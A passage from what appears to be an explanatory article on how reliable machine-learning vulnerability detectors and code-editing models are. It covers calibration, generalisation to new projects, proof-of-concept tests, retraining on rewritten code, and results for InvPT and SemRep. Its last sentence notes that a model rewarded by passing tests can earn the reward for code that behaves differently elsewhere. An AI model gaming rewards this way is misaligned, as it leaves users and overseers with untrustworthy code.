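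One of the corrections, temperature scaling, raised CodeBERT's error in vulnerability detection from 14.6% to 20.3%. The researchers divided the finished score by a constant, whereas the usual version adjusts the network's raw outputs, so this result may not apply to the usual version. More broadly, a prediction counts as right here if it matches Devign's label, but Risse and colleagues found many of those labels to be wrong.

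The test programs also came from the same collections as the training programs, which is the easy case. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) examined detectors on unfamiliar code. Switching to a new project harmed their reliability far more than the measured distance between the new and old code would predict. A detector could therefore do badly on a company's code even if that code looks close to the training data. The most useful warning sign was local, which suggests comparing a function with its nearest neighbours in the training data rather than with the data as a whole. This requires access to the training data, so a team using a commercial model would have to fit its cut-off on its own labelled code and check it again for each new project.

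*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) describes CodeDenoise, which doesn't rely on the model's confidence. It renames variables in each incoming program and uses the model's answers to estimate whether the original prediction was wrong. This can catch answers that depend on a name, but it is unlikely to catch a detector that flags both a bug and its fix if renaming variables doesn't change the detector's answers.

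### Answers that a developer can run

A team needs to trust a model less when the answer comes with something a computer can run. Recall the function `put`, which writes to `buf[n]` without checking `n`. Suppose a model reports an overflow there and supplies this test:

```c
char buf[10];
put(buf, 10);
```

A developer compiles the program with a memory checker, which stops the program when it accesses memory outside the reserved space. If the program stops inside `put`, the overflow is real, whether the model found it by following the data or by reacting to the name `buf`. Programmers call this a proof of concept. It is also easy to turn into a paired test, since the program should stop with the old version of `put` and run normally with the repaired one.

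The test shows that `put` overflows when called with 10, but not whether the real program ever calls it that way. The same uncertainty made single functions so hard to label. A stronger proof of concept runs the whole program with an input that a user or attacker could send.

Running code helps with repairs too, but a program can run and still be wrong. *SEMREP* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes a model that had to make a program send its requests to several language models in parallel. Running the first attempt revealed a missing import. The second attempt ran without errors and was faster than the original, but it returned the answers in the order they arrived, so an answer could end up in another model's place in the list. A test that only checked for errors would have passed, and even a test of the order could pass if the answers happened to arrive in the right sequence.

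Many faults don't crash anything. A program that shows one customer another customer's invoice may run without errors, and a test can expose the fault only if someone has written down who is allowed to see what. If the model writes the test itself, it may build its own misunderstanding into the expected result. Faults that depend on timing may not appear in the one run the team tries.

The biggest gap is the faults that the model never reports. Suppose a codebase has 100 faults, and the model finds 40 and can write a working proof of concept for 30. A team that reads only confirmed reports has no false alarms to deal with, but it misses the 10 faults that the model found and could not demonstrate, as well as the 60 that it never found. Requiring proof can therefore lower recall but not raise it. This requirement makes a model safe to use as an extra source of bug reports, but it doesn't justify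 skipping the analyser or the human review when the model reports nothing. To justify that, the team needs the recall measured on its bug-and-fix pairs.

### Retraining on altered code

If a model fails the test and the team has access to its weights, more training might remove the weakness. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) trained networks to withstand an adversary that applies a sequence of meaning-preserving changes, and reported significant gains in robustness. But a model may become robust only to the kinds of edit used in training. Hooda and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on programs with four familiar kinds of edit, such as renaming and exchanging loops. This helped most against the same kinds of edit and only slightly against 20 new kinds they had generated with a language model. An acceptance test for a retrained model should therefore include edits that were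 not used in training.

Suneja and colleagues at IBM tried to make their overflow detectors rely more on the fault itself, and measured success by the ratio of signal-aware recall to ordinary recall. The less demanding of their two methods was to train on simple programs before complex ones. This raised the graph network's ratio by up to 32% on s-bAbI, but it didn't help the other two architectures there, and it didn't help on Juliet.

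Adding shortened programs to the training data raised the ratio far more than reordering did. On s-bAbI, an extra 2% was enough to beat the best result from reordering. On Juliet, the ratio rose to slightly over 60%, 4.8 times its starting value, but only after the researchers had added nearly ten times as many programs as were in the original set. Each added program also needed a reliable label, which the static analyser Infer supplied. On code from real projects, where improvement would matter most, the ratio rose by just 13.3% with shortened programs and 3.5% with reordering.

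The encoders that He and colleagues tested in 2026 lost 20 to 50 points on rewritten programs. Their remedy, InvPT, continues pretraining on Java and Python functions and rewritten versions of them. It trains the network to represent versions of the same function more similarly and different functions less similarly. This takes about 80 GPU-hours per model on Nvidia's H100 chips, far less than training from scratch. On rewritten programs, He and colleagues report median gains of 8.1 points for clone detection and 3.6 for classification.

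InvPT reduced accuracy on ordinary code little or not at all. For clone detection on Java programs, CodeBERT's score rose from 51.2% to 59.3% on rewritten code and from 77.3% to 82.4% on the originals. The models also improved on C and C++, although InvPT had rewritten no code in those languages. Training on rewritten programs without making their representations more similar gave smaller gains. Still, most of the original drop in performance on rewritten code remained, and the test used the same six kinds of edit as the training, though in new combinations. The researchers also didn't compare InvPT with the simpler option of adding rewritten programs during fine-tuning.

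SemRep, the method that Li and colleagues propose, applies a similar idea to a language model that edits code on request. Before learning to edit, the model practises writing programs that behave the same as a given one. It earns a reward if its version compiles and produces the same outputs on a set of tests. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave a second copy of the model, QwQ-32B, the same amount of training but spent all of it on editing. The table shows the percentage of editing tasks each model solved, and the percentage whose result stayed the same after the researchers altered the description, syntax or layout:

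| Model | Solved originally | Solved after changes | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| QwQ-32B, trained on editing only | 53.7 | 50.9 | 75.0 |
| QwQ-32B with SemRep | 57.4 | 53.7 | 88.9 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 57.4 | 53.7 | 83.3 |

The last column suggests that SemRep improved robustness, since 25% of the results changed for the model trained only on editing and 11% for the one with SemRep. The accuracy scores don't show this difference, because accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points for all four models after the changes. Some of the improvement may be lower run-to-run variation, which the comparison doesn't measure separately. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that if the tests exercise only a small part of a program, the model can earn the reward for a version that behaves differently everywhere else.
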